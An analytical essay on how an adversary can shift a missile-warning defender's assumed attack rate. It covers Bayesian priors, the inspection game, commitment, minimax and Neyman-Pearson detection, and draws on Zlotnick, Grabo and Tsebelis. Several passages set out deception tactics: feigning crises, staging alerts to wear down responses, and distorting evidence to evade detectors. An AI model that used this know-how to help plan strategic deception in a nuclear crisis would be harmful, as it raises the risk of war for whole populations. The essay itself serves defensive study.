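# How an adversary can manipulate a defender's assumed rate of attack

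## What an assumed attack rate does in missile warning, and how an opponent can move it

A missile warning system is the set of satellites, radars, computers and staff that a state uses to try to detect a missile attack in time to respond. Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile, and ground radars track the missile itself some minutes later. Either kind of sensor can miss a real launch, and aurora, solar glare or electronic interference can cause a false alarm. The people who receive an alarm must therefore decide how far to believe it. Their decision depends partly on how probable an attack was before the alarm, which no sensor measures.

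That starting probability is the prior, or assumed attack rate. A defender who thinks an attack is nearly impossible will look for a fault in the equipment, but may not do so after a week of expecting an attack. An opponent can therefore influence the decision without interfering with any sensor, by changing what the defender assumes. The target is the adjustment rule, the procedure by which the defender raises or lowers the prior, which may be a written instruction, a habit of mind or a piece of software. There are almost no nuclear cases on which to test such manipulation. Most of what researchers know about it comes from conventional war, psychology and computer security, and only some of that applies to missile warning.

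### One alarm, three priors

Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a probability, is easiest to use in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is with an attack than without one. The posterior is the probability of attack after the defender has weighed the evidence. Zlotnick applied the rule to warning of war in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an article the CIA released in 1994. In his example, foreign troops deploy to a border. If such a deployment is twice as likely before a war as otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 2, and an analyst who started at odds of 1 to 9 doubles them to 2 to 9, which raises the probability of war from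 10% to about 18%.

Suppose a missile detector reports once a day whether an attack is under way. It raises the alarm on 99% of days with an attack and 0.1% of days without one, which means about one false alarm every three years. Its likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990, far better than anything an analyst gets from troop movements.

| Prior for one day | Same as one attack in | Posterior after one alarm | Posterior after two independent alarms |
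|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2,700 years | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27 years | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 days | 91% | 99.99% |

The sensor evidence in the third column is the same in every row. How much the differences matter depends on the threshold, the posterior at which the defender acts. With a threshold of 50%, one alarm is enough only if the prior is above about 1 in 1,000. The opponent therefore only needs to move the defender's prior across that value, not control the defender's beliefs in detail.

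The last column shows why the United States looks for "dual phenomenology", a satellite and a radar that detect the same launch by different physics. A second detector of the same quality multiplies the odds by another 990, but only if the two detectors err independently. They don't when the rocket is real but isn't an attack, because a test launch or a missile fired for show sets off both. Better software is also limited, because it doesn't change the prior. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI to fuse sensor data and cut false positives, which would raise only the likelihood ratio.

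### The prior inside real procedures

In *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War"*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) identify strategic intelligence, the running estimate of how likely an attack currently is, as the equivalent of a prior in the American warning system. It serves this function even if warning staff do not multiply odds. They draw on Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, who described how NORAD, the US-Canadian aerospace defence command, combined its sources. NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and a positive indication from any two justified a high-confidence assessment. Blair saw the danger that high tension would count as one positive indication, so a false alarm from a single sensor would be enough to justify a high-confidence assessment.

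In the table, a crisis could substitute for radar evidence, and it could also change what counted as evidence. Barrett and colleagues, again citing Blair, report that NORAD worried enough about sabotage and jamming to treat an unexplained sensor outage during a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack, although it would have been a maintenance problem on a quiet day. They describe a broadly similar Russian practice, in which satellite confirmation is likely to matter less once forces are on high alert, though radar data alone might then have to meet somewhat stricter criteria.

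These descriptions cover Cold War and 1990s procedures, and the current ones are secret. A more recent source is a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction, which the command released in redacted form. As Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, reads it, each warning role trades performance against anomalous reports, and the instruction calls this relationship "adjustable". For theatre warning, which covers shorter-range missiles aimed at forces in a region, commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed. In peacetime, a theatre warning operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, but in a crisis or war the site commander may reduce that to one. The second action guards against slips of the hand, so dropping it does not itself change the prior, and the rule applies to theatre warning rather than to the decision to launch nuclear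 weapons. Still, the rule lets commanders loosen a safeguard when tension rises, and an opponent can raise tension.

### Why the defender has to assume a number

Forecasters of rain or burglary can count past cases, but no state has ever fired nuclear missiles at a country with a missile warning system, so a defender can count only days without an attack. If the daily chance were constant, fifty years without an attack would rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate above about 6% a year, or 1 in 6,000 a day. Daily rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million would both remain plausible. After the same alarm, the probability of a real attack would be 9% at the first rate and 0.1% at the second.

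There is even less evidence for crises. Barrett and colleagues identify the Cuban Missile Crisis as the main case of US forces at significantly raised strategic alert, which lasted thirty days from 22 October 1962. Thirty days without an attack rule out only daily rates above roughly 10%, so a prior of 1 in 100 is consistent with the record. Even this limit assumes a constant chance of attack, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because governments change their minds. Zlotnick pointed out that a hypothesis about Soviet policy in January is not quite the same hypothesis in February, so old evidence becomes less relevant.

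That leaves judgement, which varies widely. On 30 August 1969 the CIA asked six senior analysts from six of its offices how likely the Soviet Union was to launch a nuclear attack on China during September. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* gives their answers as 20%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%. No attack came. In odds, the highest answer is about 23 times the lowest. Suppose all six had then received a piece of evidence ten times more probable if no attack was coming than if one was. The lowest estimate would have fallen to about 2% and the highest only to 36%. This is a small sample, and the analysts were forecasting whether one foreign country would attack another within a month, not judging an alarm. But they had good intelligence and days to think, which a warning crew does not.

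*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats the American warning system as a problem of imperfect signals. It takes probability as a degree of belief and acknowledges that the figures may be "fuzzy" because there is little evidence behind them. Agreeing on terms is also difficult. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) recalls US military planners who argued for more than ninety minutes over what would count as an unmistakable sign of war and disagreed more at the end than at the start.

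### Why move it in a crisis

A defender who keeps one fixed prior will be badly served some of the time, whether the prior is low or high. With a prior of 1 in a million, a correct alarm from the invented detector implies only a 0.1% chance of attack. Raising the prior to 1 in 100 makes every false alarm, about one in three years, look like a near-certain attack. Missile flight times usually leave little time to gather more evidence. For an American president facing intercontinental missiles, Barrett and colleagues assumed between 8 and 22.5 minutes of decision time if the response had to wait for confirmed attack. For missiles from a nearby submarine, their most likely value was effectively zero. With so little time, the defender's decision depends heavily on the rate of attack assumed beforehand.

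The defender therefore raises the prior when relations worsen and lowers it when they improve. This is reasonable if attacks are more likely in a crisis. Nearly everyone believes they are, though nobody can check this for nuclear attack. But it also means that a technical fault in a crisis occurs when the prior is higher and forces are readier. Podvig (2025) judges that the danger from false alarms could increase significantly in a crisis, or in a period as tense as the autumn of 1983.

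### Waiting for calm, feigning a crisis, staging alerts

The simplest way to exploit such a defender is to put off the attack until a period of calm has lowered the prior. The real alarm then comes when the defender is most sceptical. Waiting requires little besides patience, and it leaves no trace because nothing happens. Grabo, who worked for decades as a US warning analyst, found in *Strategic Warning* that an apparent lull before an attack is common even without deliberate deception. The large, visible preparations are often complete weeks earlier, and timing is the easiest part of a plan to change. Japan chose a Sunday for Pearl Harbor because most US ships would then be in port. Her cases involve armies and fleets that had to assemble first. Missile forces on permanent alert need less visible preparation, so waiting is probably even easier for their owners.

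A feigned crisis instead raises the defender's assumed rate of attack. The opponent makes visible preparations or threats so that attack seems more likely, and weak evidence is then enough to set off an alarm. An opponent may want this even from a defender with nuclear weapons, and the most common motive is coercion. Grabo notes that states often prepare for war in the hope that the threat alone will bring capitulation, and a threat works only if it is believed. Another motive is to exhaust the defender. Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* (1987) describes large mobilisations as very expensive, disruptive and alarming to the public, so an opponent who can provoke them at little expense gains an advantage. The opponent can also learn the defender's procedures by watching which units disperse, which radio networks become active and how long the defender takes to stand down. The time taken to stand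 down is close to a direct measurement of the adjustment rule.

A third party may want to provoke a war between two others, since it could gain from the war and would not be the obvious target of retaliation. Barrett and colleagues include a related possibility in their model, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a nuclear terrorist explosion for the start of the other's attack. They had so little evidence that they let the probability of the explosion resembling such an attack lie anywhere between zero and one.

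A state that feigns a crisis itself risks provoking the defender into attacking. Grabo warns that mobilisation and combat alerts may deter an attack, but may also trigger a pre-emptive strike or start a sequence of moves that ends in a war neither side wanted. Over a thirty-day crisis, the invented detector has about a 3% chance of at least one false alarm. If the feigned crisis has raised the defender's prior to 1 in 100, the defender will take that alarm to mean a 91% chance of attack when the true chance is nil, and may respond by striking the opponent's cities. A coercer wants to frighten the defender without pushing it past the threshold for a strike, but has no reliable way to know where that threshold is.

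An opponent can stage alerts by arranging activity that triggers a warning although no attack follows. The opponent benefits later, when the defender responds less strongly to a real warning. Against missile warning, the means could include test launches, bomber flights towards a border or radar jamming. Grabo gives a possible example from Korea. For at least a year before the North invaded in June 1950, about one report a month alleged that it would attack on a particular date, and the June report got no more credence than the others. She thought that North Korean or Soviet intelligence might have planted most or all of these reports, but that nobody can ever know. Copple describes Egypt's yearly exercises before 1973 as a deliberate use of the same method. Staging alerts also has drawbacks for the opponent, since each one reveals something about its forces and may provoke a response.

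### Attack rate, reliability and response

The rate of attack, the reliability of warning and the willingness to respond are separate things, but people often confuse them when they say that repeated false alarms make a defender "think attack is less likely". The rate of attack is how often attacks come, and the prior is an estimate of it. The reliability of warning is the share of warnings that are followed by an attack. Willingness to respond is what operators and leaders will do at a given posterior.

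American records show how far the first two can differ. Barrett and colleagues cite between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983, the routine first step in reviewing a possible launch, and either none or two a year of the more serious threat assessment conferences. No attack followed any of them. The share of warnings followed by attack was therefore zero, but this does not show that the rate of attack was also zero.

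Staged alerts directly reduce the reliability of alarms. Suppose the true attack rate is 1 in 10,000 a day, and the opponent stages an alert that convinces the invented detector on one day in a hundred. Alarms on peaceful days become about eleven times as common. The share of alarms that are followed by an attack drops from 9% to 0.9%, though the opponent is no less likely to attack than before. A careful defender accounts for this by lowering the likelihood ratio from 990 to 90 and leaves the prior unchanged. The defender is right to trust alarms less, because they now carry less information, and can recover that information only by learning to tell staged activity from real attacks.

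A careless rule, by comparison, might halve the prior after every false alarm. Ten staged alerts would then lower the prior from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000, and the posterior on an unchanged alarm from 91% to 1%. An opponent who knows the rule can work out how many alerts to stage. As evidence about the rate of attack, ten false alarms amount to ten days without an attack, but the rule wrongly counts each alarm as a separate piece of evidence. If anything, the defender has a reason to raise the prior, because an opponent who stages alerts may be preparing to use them.

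In practice a low prior also affects the other quantities. Grabo saw no reason for analysts in 1950 to give the June report extra weight, because its sources were doubtful. She put more of the blame on the general disbelief that North Korea would attack, which had led to a lack of effort in collecting intelligence on the country. Zlotnick noticed that a low prior can also affect how analysts judge a report's accuracy. An analyst in 1962 may have doubted Cuban refugees' sightings of missiles because he thought Moscow would not be so foolish as to send any. He would then be counting the low prior twice, once openly and once hidden in the likelihood ratio.

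A low probability of attack can still justify action, so the decision to respond is separate from the estimate. Grabo suggests that a 10% estimate of an attack on Pearl Harbor in early December 1941 would probably have been enough to disperse the fleet. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst who must choose when to alert a leader, and the choice depends on the leader's preferences and the time needed to respond as well as the updated probabilities. Warning fatigue, the weaker response to warnings after repeated false ones, can therefore set in while everyone's estimate of the attack rate stays the same. Fatigue and a lowered prior can both leave an alarm unanswered, but they need different remedies. Fatigue calls for retraining the crew and a badly adjusted prior calls for a better adjustment rule, and neither remedy fixes the other problem.

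Nor has anyone measured how likely leaders are to launch on a mistaken but serious attack indication. Barrett and colleagues estimated this probability for calm times from one case, the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, after which Russian leaders did not launch. They had no cases for a crisis, so they treated every probability from zero to one as equally plausible. The resulting averages, one third for calm times and one half for a crisis, reflect the shortage of cases more than any knowledge of leaders.

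### A hazard that reads the forecast

A weather service also issues false alarms, and a run of them can make its warnings less reliable and the public less likely to respond. But forecasts and false alarms don't change how often storms occur, so past counts remain a fair guide to the future.

An opponent can see a defender's forecast and respond to it. Zlotnick met this problem when he tried to apply Bayes' rule to the Cuban crisis. President Kennedy had warned publicly that the United States would take a grave view of strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst applying the rule mechanically would reason that such a warning is more likely if missiles are on the way, and would raise the odds of a shipment. Yet Kennedy presumably hoped that the warning would lower them. Zlotnick called such a statement causal evidence because it influences the opponent's policy. He argued that Bayes' rule still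 applies in principle, but that in practice the analyst does better to estimate directly how far the statement would shift even odds.

A prior that depends on the defender's own actions, because the opponent responds to them, is called a strategic (or endogenous) prior. The inspection game, a standard model of an inspector and a potential violator, describes this dependence exactly. Ten years without an attack may show that the opponent never wanted to attack, or equally that it wanted to but saw that the defender was ready. In the second case, a defender that lowers its prior because of those ten years, and becomes less ready as a result, removes what was deterring the attack. Raising the prior is no safer because, as Grabo points out, the same alert can deter one opponent and provoke another into striking first.

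## Game theory of a single encounter: why the attack rate answers to the defence

The obvious method for a decision with two acts, two states of the world and a probability is to choose the act with the higher expected value, but this assumes that the state of the world does not depend on the act. *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) compares two such decisions. Someone without an umbrella can use the forecast's chance of rain to decide whether to go out, because the decision does not affect the weather. The assumption fails for a driver in a hurry who is deciding whether to speed when police may be about, because police patrol more when drivers speed and prefer to relax when nobody does.

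Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a reasoning opponent as a fixed probability. The name refers to the castaway, who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint and began to fortify his house. A defender makes this mistake by taking the past rate of attack as given when deciding how ready to be.

He traced the error to two meanings of "probability". The chance of rain is a frequency, and publishing it helps everyone. A rational opponent, however, may randomize, choosing its probability of attack so that nobody can outguess it, and it has every reason to keep that probability secret.

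### The inspection game applied to warning

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the inspection game to work on arms control and disarmament in the 1960s. In a version for warning, the defender chooses to be ready or relaxed and the opponent chooses to attack or wait, each without first seeing the other's choice. Being ready means taking a costly protective posture, such as dispersing aircraft and putting extra crews on duty, without launching anything.

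| | Opponent attacks | Opponent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Defender relaxed | Defender loses L, opponent gains G | Both get 0 |
| Defender ready | Defender loses c + l, opponent loses P | Defender loses c, opponent gets 0 |

A defender who is ready loses c whether or not an attack comes, but readiness cuts the damage of an attack from L to l. For readiness to be worthwhile, c must be smaller than L − l.

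No cell of this table is stable. The opponent attacks if the defender is relaxed and waits if the defender is ready, while the defender gets ready if the opponent attacks and relaxes if the opponent waits. In the only equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, both sides choose at random with fixed probabilities.

Let a be the probability of attack. A relaxed defender expects to lose aL and a ready one c + al. If one of these were smaller, the defender would always choose it and the opponent would exploit that, so in equilibrium they are equal:

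aL = c + al, which gives a = c / (L − l)

Let r be the probability that the defender is ready. The opponent must be equally indifferent between attacking and waiting:

(1 − r)G − rP = 0, which gives r = G / (G + P)

With invented figures of c = 1, L = 100, l = 50, G = 1 and P = 9, in arbitrary units of loss, the attack rate is 1/50, or 2% per encounter, and the defender is ready 10% of the time. The defender's expected loss is 2 whether relaxed (0.02 × 100) or ready (1 + 0.02 × 50).

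Each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs. Suppose the defender makes failure much worse for the opponent by raising P from 9 to 99. Attacking is no longer worthwhile, so the opponent attacks less. The defender then relaxes until attacking is worthwhile again. Readiness ends at 1% instead of 10%, while the attack rate is still 2% and the defender's loss is still 2. Tsebelis proved the same result for fines and crime, and for rewards for obeying the law. Making the opponent greedier, by doubling G to 2, raises readiness to 18% but also leaves the attack rate at 2%.

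The defender's cost of readiness, c, does change the attack rate. Halving c to 0.5 halves the rate to 1% and the expected loss to 1. Tsebelis likewise advised regulators to change how often people break a rule by changing the payoffs of the agency that monitors it. For warning, this means that lowering the cost of readiness reduces attacks more than a fiercer threat does, at least when the defender cannot bind itself in advance. A past attack rate is also poor evidence of hostility, because the 2% in this game reflects the defender's cost of readiness and would be the same whether the opponent was mildly or strongly tempted to attack.

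Tsebelis argued that the result doesn't require players to calculate perfectly. He obtained the same rates when each side knew only its own payoffs and was slightly unsure of the other's, and when both sides switched to whichever strategy had worked better. His empirical support was weaker. He cited a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences that found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. Finding no effect in noisy crime figures fits his theory, but it also fits several others, and thousands of offenders are not much like one government. Laboratory tests such as *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) check more directly whether people play this way.

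### What commitment is worth

The equilibrium is bad for the defender. Even permanent readiness would reduce the loss from 2 to 1, because the opponent would never attack. But a defender who chooses afresh each time can't stay permanently ready, because readiness seems wasteful once attacks stop.

Now suppose the defender can commit in advance to a level of readiness that it cannot later lower. At 11% readiness, an attack earns the opponent 0.89 × 1 − 0.11 × 9, or −0.10, so the opponent waits. The defender's only loss is then the 0.11 from maintaining readiness. With readiness just above 10%, that loss falls to about 0.1, a twentieth of the equilibrium loss. Avenhaus and colleagues describe this as leadership, in which the inspector announces and commits to a strategy and the other side has to respond.

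A defender can therefore benefit when an opponent anticipates the rule. Here the defender gains because the opponent has worked out the rule correctly. The opponent must know the average readiness but not today's draw. If it doesn't know the average, the commitment won't deter it. If it can tell a ready day from a relaxed one, it will attack on the first relaxed day, and the defender's expected loss at 11% readiness rises to about 89. A fixed schedule, with readiness every ninth day, has the right average but lets the opponent predict every draw. Tying readiness to public events, such as a speech or a troop movement, also reveals the draw if the opponent can watch or cause those events.

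Galinkin, Pountourakis and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game*, modelled something close to this distinction for computer networks. Their attacker takes over machines one at a time. Both the attack and harmless activity can trigger alerts, and the defender shuts the network down once the number of alerts reaches a threshold. The attacker keeps what it has taken if it gets out in time and gets nothing if it is caught. An attacker that knows the threshold and can see the count leaves when the count reaches the threshold. One that knows only the alert rates for attacks and harmless activity can still calculate the threshold, because a rational defender would have used the same rates to set it, but has to guess when to leave. Across 400 combinations of alert rates, attackers with full knowledge did much better than the others. Those that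 knew neither the rates nor the count did very poorly unless they could practise against the defender first. A missile attack is not a long series of small thefts, so the size of the advantage doesn't carry over, but the value of hiding the current count probably does.

Commitment can also fail if the defender misjudges the opponent. If G is 2 rather than 1, deterrence needs more than 18% readiness, so a defender committed to 11% faces certain attack and an expected loss of about 95. Readiness of 20% would guard against this error at a cost of only 0.2, since it deters the attacker for any G up to 2.25.

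The same order of moves works for setting detectors. In *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2018), a traffic operator chooses the false-alarm rate of the detector at each junction before an attacker picks which signals to tamper with. More sensitive detectors catch tampering sooner but raise more false alarms for staff to investigate. The operator chooses the settings by working out how the attacker would best respond to them, and does not need a count of past attacks. The best settings proved hard to compute, so the researchers used an approximate search. The attacker in this model gains more the longer the tampering goes undetected, so the model is closer to a slow infiltration than to a missile strike.

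### The dispute over Tsebelis's result

Tsebelis's claim that penalties don't affect crime soon drew objections, which he and two critics debated in *Crime and Punishment*, a three-part exchange (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990). Bianco thought the game should be repeated, because a single encounter is the wrong model for parties who keep meeting. That matters for warning, where the same states face each other for decades and can base each choice on earlier ones. Ordeshook held that two players are too few and accused Tsebelis of technical errors. Tsebelis defended his original analysis.

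Ordeshook's complaint about numbers applies to nuclear warning, where a defender may face several possible attackers. Suppose a second opponent gains 2 from a successful attack and loses 9 from a failed one, and the same readiness protects against both opponents. The defender must now be ready 18% of the time to make the second opponent indifferent between attacking and not attacking, and at that level the first never attacks. The attack rate still depends on the defender's payoffs, but all the attacks come from the state with the strongest incentive to attack. A single attack rate estimated for both opponents together would be wrong for each.

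Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, made the more damaging criticism by showing that the result fails when the policy-maker moves first. For example, if a defender is bound to 5% readiness, the opponent gains by attacking when P = 9 and so always attacks, but never attacks when P is above 19. In 1989 Tsebelis had considered police who choose their patrol rate first and concluded that the equilibrium would not change. He reasoned that if they patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, crime would stop and they would want to cut back. That is true only if the police are free to cut back. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the defender can commit, which depends on institutions rather than mathematics.

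Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also found that, when both sides move at once, the result holds only for all-or-nothing choices and small changes in payoffs. In a later reply, *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) obtained his result again in two models, one where both sides are unsure of each other's payoffs and one with several possible crimes. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) had already judged, in *Crime and Punishment*, that his critique of decision theory had "weathered the storm" of commentary.

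Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, reconciled much of this for an inspector who cannot commit. In his model, a firm chooses among several levels of compliance. Small changes in the fines do not change the firm's behaviour, as Tsebelis said, but large ones change which levels it mixes between or end the mixing.

Suppose the opponent could also make a limited strike, which gains it 0.3 against a relaxed defender and loses it 3 against a ready one. With the defender ready 10% of the time, the limited strike loses slightly on average, so the opponent mixes only between waiting and a full attack. Raising the penalty P for a full attack from 9 to 10 would not change how often full attacks come. Raising it to 12 would make the limited strike the better gamble, and the opponent would switch to it. If readiness saves the defender only 25 against a limited strike, the equilibrium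 attack rate becomes 1/25, or 4%, so the heavier penalty leads to attacks that are smaller but twice as frequent. A defender who saw this and raised its prior would have the rate right but could easily misjudge why it rose.

### When attack never pays

So far we have assumed that the opponent gains by attacking a relaxed defender (G is positive). This is doubtful between states whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike. If retaliation follows whether or not the warning system works, G is negative and the opponent does best to wait whatever the defender does. The defender can then relax, and the equilibrium attack rate is zero.

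Even so, no sensible defender would assume a prior of zero, because the game may be the wrong one. Tsebelis allowed for this in 1989, inferring that when a game has a single stable outcome but observers see a mixture of outcomes, they are looking at a mixture of games. For nuclear warning, the mixture has at least three parts.

The opponent may be of a different type from the one the defender expects, with leaders who think they could win. Let t be the probability that the opponent is a hostile type with the original payoffs, a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, and suppose that every other type always waits. If t is above 2%, the hostile type attacks just often enough to bring the overall rate to 2%. If t is below 2%, the defender has no reason to get ready, so the hostile type always attacks and the overall rate is t. The prior is therefore t or 2%, whichever is smaller. Below 2% it behaves like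 an ordinary uncertain quantity, and intelligence about the opponent's leaders matters again. Commitment is still worthwhile in that range if t exceeds 0.1%, because the defender's expected loss is about 0.1 from deterring the hostile type and 100t from ignoring it.

A desperate government may expect to lose w by doing nothing, because it fears a first strike or its own collapse. It then does better by attacking unless the defender's readiness exceeds (G + w)/(G + P). With w = 5, the defender has to be ready 60% of the time, compared with 10% when w = 0. With w = 9, no amount of readiness deters an attack, since a failed attack is no worse than waiting. Measures that frighten the opponent can raise w, so a defender may increase the attack rate while trying to lower it.

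A launch by accident or through a mistaken order does not depend on the payoffs in the table, so a fixed probability is a fair approximation for this part of the prior. It is imperfect because an opponent that keeps its forces on higher alert in response to the defender's may also make more mistakes.

This description probably fits nuclear deterrence better than the mixed equilibrium. If each crisis, or even each year, were an encounter, an opponent that attacked in 2% of encounters would have attacked by now. But we can't tell from the absence of attacks which of the three doubts deserves most weight, and the doubts call for different responses. Readiness deters the hostile type and limits the damage from an accident, but it may make a desperate government more desperate.

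### Minimax rules

A defender who cannot trust any estimate of the opponent can try the minimax rule instead, which has the smallest worst-case expected loss over all possible priors. The rule makes most sense if the loss includes only what a better choice would have avoided, since some damage from an attack is unavoidable. The loss is then 100 − 51 = 49 for being relaxed during an attack and 1 for being ready when no attack comes.

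Without a sensor, a defender who is ready with probability r has an expected avoidable loss of 49(1 − r) from misses if an attack comes, and r from false alarms if it doesn't. Raising r reduces the first loss and increases the second, so the minimax rule, which minimises the larger of the two, makes them equal. That happens at r = 98%, where both are 0.98.

The matching prior is the least favourable prior, the one at which the defender's best response has the highest expected loss. At a prior of a, the expected loss is 49a from relaxing and 1 − a from staying ready. The smaller of these is greatest when they are equal, at a = 2%. The inspection game gives the same 2% because there, too, the defender is indifferent between the two choices at that rate.

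However, the readiness rate is 98% under the minimax rule but only 10% in the inspection game. Minimax leaves out the opponent's payoffs, so using it amounts to assuming that the enemy aims only to maximise the defender's avoidable loss, however much it harms itself. Real opponents want territory, survival or concessions, and they fear retaliation. Against the opponent in the table, 98% readiness works, but it costs nearly ten times as much as committing to a rate just above 10%.

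A good sensor makes the excess more obvious. Suppose the defender uses the invented daily detector again, with its likelihood ratio of 990, and each day is one encounter. The minimax defender gets ready after every alarm and on about a third of the days without one. The least favourable prior is now 67%, so the rule guards against an attack on two days out of three, a rate nobody believes.

The remedy is to apply minimax over a bounded range of priors. The defender states the lowest and highest attack rates it considers credible and minimises its worst expected loss within that range. If the whole range lies below the least favourable prior, the defender should act as if the highest rate were true. For a range of 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 a day, this means getting ready after an alarm and relaxing otherwise. The worst expected loss is then about 0.0015 a day, compared with 0.33 under unrestricted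 minimax.

The defender responds to an alarm in the same way for any upper limit on the attack rate between about 1 in 48,500 and 67%, so an opponent who shifts the defender's beliefs within that range achieves nothing. To make the defender ignore a single alarm, the opponent has to push the limit below 1 in 48,500. Fifty quiet years leave open a limit of 1 in 6,000, which is well inside the range.

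This reassurance applies to responses that do little harm and can be reversed, which a launch does not and cannot. If a mistaken launch is as bad as a missed attack, the defender should launch only when the probability of an attack exceeds 50%, and one alarm raises it that far only if the prior is above roughly 1 in 1,000. A defender who acts on the top of a range that reaches 1 in 100 would therefore launch on a single alarm, even a false one. An opponent who feigned a crisis would need to raise only the top of the range to create this danger. For such a response, the upper limit needs as much protection from manipulation as the lower one, and the choice of both remains a matter of judgement.

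### Tests without a prior, and random thresholds

Another way to stop an adversary from manipulating the prior is to use the Neyman-Pearson test, a standard statistical method that doesn't need one. The defender fixes the highest false-alarm rate it will tolerate and catches as many attacks as possible within that limit. The best such test raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio passes a threshold.

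A fixed threshold still implies an assumed rate of attack. In the example, readiness is worthwhile when the posterior odds of attack exceed 1 to 49. A defender who responds only to likelihood ratios above 100 is therefore acting as if the prior odds were 1 to 4,900, even if no one has stated them. The advantage of a fixed threshold is that an adversary cannot shift it with a run of quiet days or staged alerts.

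But the attacker can still tamper with the evidence. Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, study an attacker who sits between a computer user and a detector, knows whether the user is normal or abnormal, and can alter the user's messages. The more the altered messages differ from the originals, the more the attacker's payoff is reduced. The researchers compare a passive detector, which treats messages as unaltered, with a proactive one designed to anticipate tampering.

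Against the passive detector the attacker leaves normal messages alone and makes abnormal ones less likely to fall where they would raise an alarm. If λ is the price of distortion, the attacker's best choice turns a detection rate of D into

D e^(−1/λ) / (1 − D + D e^(−1/λ))

With D = 99%, detection falls to 40% at λ = 0.2 and to below 0.5% at λ = 0.1. The false-alarm rate stays the same, so the operator sees no sign of a problem.

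The proactive detector does better, though still worse than a detector that faces no attacker. It uses the altered messages as clues to what the attacker is doing and changes its alarm region accordingly. This calculation uses the probability that a user is abnormal, so the detector again depends on a prior that an opponent can influence. The defender therefore has to choose between a test that ignores the attack rate and one that adapts to the attacker.

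How far this applies to missiles depends on λ. Records of computer activity are easy to change, but the heat of a large rocket is difficult to disguise, so infrared evidence is probably much harder to distort than the evidence in Hu and colleagues' network intrusion example. Their attacker also wants only to hide, so the model includes no incentive for an opponent to stage alerts that make peaceful days look like attacks.

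When evidence comes in a few coarse grades, a Neyman-Pearson test may have no fixed threshold that gives exactly the permitted false-alarm rate. Hu and colleagues' passive detector may therefore randomise its decision when the likelihood ratio is exactly at the threshold. A defender facing an opponent has a stronger reason to randomise. Suppose warning evidence comes in ten grades and the opponent can keep the evidence of an attack down to grade 2. A known threshold at grade 3 misses the attack every time. A threshold drawn afresh each day, with all ten grades equally likely, catches it 20% of the time, which is enough to deter an opponent who breaks even at a 10% chance of being caught. However, the defender gets more false alarms on days when the draw is low.

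The defender also responds at random when the daily detector is added to the inspection game. If the defender got ready after every alarm, attacks would almost always fail and would stop, and then every alarm would be false and not worth a response. In equilibrium, the detector cuts the attack rate almost a thousandfold, to about 1 in 48,500 a day, even though the defender responds to only about 10% of alarms. At that rate, one alarm raises the posterior probability of an attack to exactly 2%.

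If a defender commits to getting ready after every alarm, an attacker can expect to lose by attacking. The defender's only losses then come from false alarms, about 0.001 a day, which is half its loss without commitment. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, found that leadership by commitment can work even with imperfect instruments. In their model, the inspector announces its procedures beforehand and, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party complies even though false alarms are possible.

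A warning centre can play a mixed strategy without tossing a coin before it acts on an alarm. Tsebelis pointed out that a mixture can come from police officers with different preferences, each of whom acts quite predictably. Similarly, an opponent who does not know which commander is on duty, or how cautious that commander is, faces the same uncertainty as if the response were drawn at random. This protection weakens if identical software replaces the commanders, because an opponent who learns how one copy responds has learned how they all do.

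## Game theory over time: waiting, staging alerts and hiding in noise

The inspection game gives each side a single choice. States that watch each other for decades can also choose when to act, and an opponent can use the time before an attack to change what the defender expects. Most models of this come from economics and computer security, and none describes missile warning directly.

### When to spend a surprise

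Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, treated a means of surprise as a resource that its owner risks losing by using it. Few people will believe a double agent again after one large lie. His other examples include cracked codes, new weapons and sudden changes in standard operating procedures. The last is the closest to a staged alert. A state that holds the same exercise every spring leads its neighbour to expect another, and can exploit that expectation once by turning an exercise into an attack.

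The owner has to decide whether today's event is important enough. Axelrod illustrated the problem with a die, whose throw gives the stakes, meaning how much surprise would be worth at that moment. His figures fit a game in which a player who uses the resource wins twice the throw and stops, while a player who waits pays the throw and tries again. Using the resource on the first throw, whatever it is, earns $7 on average. Waiting for a 3 or more earns $8.25, because the average win rises to $9 and the waiting costs only 75 cents. Holding out for a 6 loses $3. The best plan is to let small opportunities pass until the stakes reach a threshold, here 3. (This is the attacker's threshold, and has nothing to do with the posterior at which the defender acts.)

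Axelrod proved that a threshold rule is best in his model, where the owner's choices do not affect the stakes. Such a rule need not be the best one in broader models where one situation can develop into another.

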